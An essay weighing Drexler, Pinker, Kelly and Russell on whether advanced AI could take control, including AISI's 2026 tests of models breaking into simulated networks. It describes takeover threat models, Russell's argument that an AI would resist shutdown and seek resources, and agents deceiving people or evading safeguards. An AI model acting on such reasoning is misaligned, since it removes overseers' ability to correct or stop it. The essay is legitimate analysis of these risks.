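In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described what very advanced AI might look like without a single general mind. He starts with the tasks, or "services", that AI systems perform. AI research is a collection of tasks, such as designing a network, gathering data and testing the result. As AI systems take over more of these tasks, they help people build better AI systems, which take over still more. Eventually AI services cover nearly every task, including developing new services.

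Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. In his talk *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he said that the "C" in the name "does the work of 'G' in AGI". The generality belongs to the whole collection of services and its ability to grow. No single system has to do everything, pursue goals of its own or rewrite itself. His example of a safe service is translation. A translator could draw on vast knowledge of the world and translate better than any human, but translation would still be its only job.

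This picture resembles Kelly's galaxy of different minds and Pinker's better and better gadgets. But Drexler expects the services to reach a superintelligent level and thinks they bring "ample risks". They could help malicious people, make products more addictive, or make it easier for somebody to build a dangerous general agent. However, people could set separate systems to compete and check each other's work, and Drexler argues that stopping them from colluding would be easy. Someone who accepts his view should therefore worry less about a single machine that takes over in pursuit of its own goals, but would keep most of the worry about what people might do with such machines.

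AI companies sell agents based on general models rather than keeping to separate services, and one model may both write software and draft contracts. Part of Drexler's advice still applies to general models, because each customer can give the model a limited job. He argued that a system can know a great deal about the world without having broad goals in it.

### Each danger needs its own evidence

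Kelly and Pinker are right that without a single scale of intelligence, "more intelligent" doesn't imply "more able to take control". Many people make that inference too quickly. If intelligence were a single quantity and control came with it, we could predict a takeover by extending a line on a graph. But Einstein was better at physics than any politician of his time, and this gave him very little power over them. Somebody who predicts that an AI will seize control has to show that it could break into computers, deceive people, obtain money and equipment, and stop anyone from switching it off. It would also have to combine these abilities over a long period while people tried to stop it.

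Language models that do better on one test usually do better on others, though, so a large improvement at programming is some evidence of an improvement at hacking. This doesn't establish that the model can hack, but it is a good reason to check whether it can.

Pinker added in 2018 that an AI without human cooperation would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". That was a fair objection to stories in which a computer conquers the world by thinking alone, but it is less reassuring now that companies connect models to the internet and let them run programs. An AI could also get people to cooperate by paying, persuading or deceiving them.

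In his 2022 debate with Aaronson, Pinker described the dangers he does expect from AI: a system for replacing workers may cause mass unemployment, one for sorting people may sort them unfairly, and one for fooling people may help criminals. He thought there would be as many hazards as there are AI systems, and each would need its own combination of "policies and patches", as falls, fires and drownings do. He worried that treating intelligence as "a kind of wonder stuff" would lead talented people to work on the wrong problems, and he wondered whether any abstract theory of AI safety would help with the real ones.

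This is sensible advice about much of AI policy. A rule against unfair hiring software, for example, doesn't require anyone to settle whether the software is intelligent. But the comparison with household accidents has two weaknesses. First, one general-purpose model can carry many of the hazards at once, so its makers may need safeguards that work across all its uses, as well as a fix for each hazard. Second, unlike a household hazard such as a swimming pool, an AI agent may find a way around a safeguard while trying to complete a task, even if nobody told it to.

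### The network attack test of December 2026

Companies and governments now assess some of the most serious AI risks one ability at a time. For example, OpenAI has a "Critical" danger threshold for cybersecurity. One way for a model to reach it is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world systems without human help. The definition doesn't mention general intelligence or a comparison with humans.

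*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a result that is relevant to this threshold. Both OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary user could make them do. AISI said the result supports OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold, according to journalist Ana Maria Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

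A model's abilities can be uneven even within hacking. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion. The report found no successful attacks against fully hardened targets, but concluded that the model could still pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

Pinker could reasonably cite this case, because the hazard and much of the response are specific. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation. Companies can patch their software and watch their networks more closely without deciding what intelligence is.

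The case also supports Russell, because nobody had to show that GPT-6 Astra was smarter than a security expert in every way before treating it as dangerous. The same model can do research calculations in physics, so this hazard came with a general-purpose system rather than a specialized hacking tool.

Testers who check one ability at a time may learn about a danger only after a company has built the model. In April 2026, a model completed AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time. Less than eight months later, two models had completed the institute's hardest simulation. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Breaking into a network is still a long way from taking control of a country, but a forecaster who waited for proof of each step would have had little warning of this step.

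### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

Pinker has another argument against an AI takeover, which is equally strong whether or not Kelly is right that intelligence is multidimensional. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Pinker wrote that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." The smartest mind on a single scale might want only to solve crosswords, and a mind with very uneven abilities might still want power even if no such scale exists.

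Pinker thinks that people expect a smart machine to be ambitious because intelligence and ambition occur together in humans. Natural selection made our ancestors compete for mates and resources, but engineers don't have to build that competitiveness into a machine. He suggests that an AI could be like the shmoos in Al Capp's comic strip, which use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* similarly argues that AI never needed to evolve and so did not develop the survival instinct that leads to a wish to dominate.

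Bostrom and Russell agree with Pinker that intelligence doesn't determine goals. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis, which Pinker regards as a fancy name for a distinction David Hume drew in the eighteenth century. They disagree with Pinker about whether an AI would seek power as a means to something else. Russell argues that a machine with almost any objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, because that would stop it from reaching the objective. More money or computing power would usually help it too. It could therefore come into conflict with people even if it had no wish to rule them.

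In the Future of Life Institute conversation, Pinker answered that complex systems don't always protect themselves. His iPhone doesn't resist when he drops it into a toilet, and a bee dies when it stings to defend its colony. Neither example fully answers Russell's argument. The phone doesn't plan anything, and the bee's death serves its colony. Russell would likewise expect a machine to accept being switched off if that served its objective. Drexler makes a better objection, that some goals are too limited to give a system any reason to gather power. For example, a translation system that has finished a page has no use for more resources.

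Pinker and Russell also argued directly about the chimpanzees. Pinker said he didn't believe in a power called intelligence that a squirrel has some of and a human has more of. Russell agreed that there isn't a single continuum but said there doesn't have to be one, because people who call humans more intelligent than chimpanzees are speaking "in broad brush". He asked which species anyone would rather be, then imagined a general whose every plan fails because the AI on the other side has already prepared for it. Pinker replied that these examples assume that systems smarter than us will compete with us. Against Kelly, Russell used the chimpanzee example only to show that people could lose such a competition despite being better at some things. Pinker's reply is fair if Russell also means the example to show that an AI would harm people.

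Most of the remaining disagreement was about how well people can specify an AI's goals. Pinker said that in the frightening stories, a machine has one crude goal, such as curing cancer, and total power to pursue it. He said that engineers don't work like that, and that even a car has brakes and a muffler as well as an engine. Russell answered that any number of goals still add up to one ranking of possible futures, and that the list of goals will always leave something out. Nobody would think to include the colour of the sky, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange. Pinker thought that testing would catch serious mistakes. Russell pointed out that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications and still missed an error.

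Despite this, Russell said he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected some early warnings, after which people would either solve the problem or restrict further development. That expectation looks optimistic in light of a comparison he borrowed from the computer scientist Danny Hillis, which treats the fossil fuel industry as a powerful machine with a badly chosen objective. Russell said people had pointed out the danger a hundred years earlier but nobody took them seriously. Pinker offered a simpler explanation, that people like energy and no one has had to pay for the damage.
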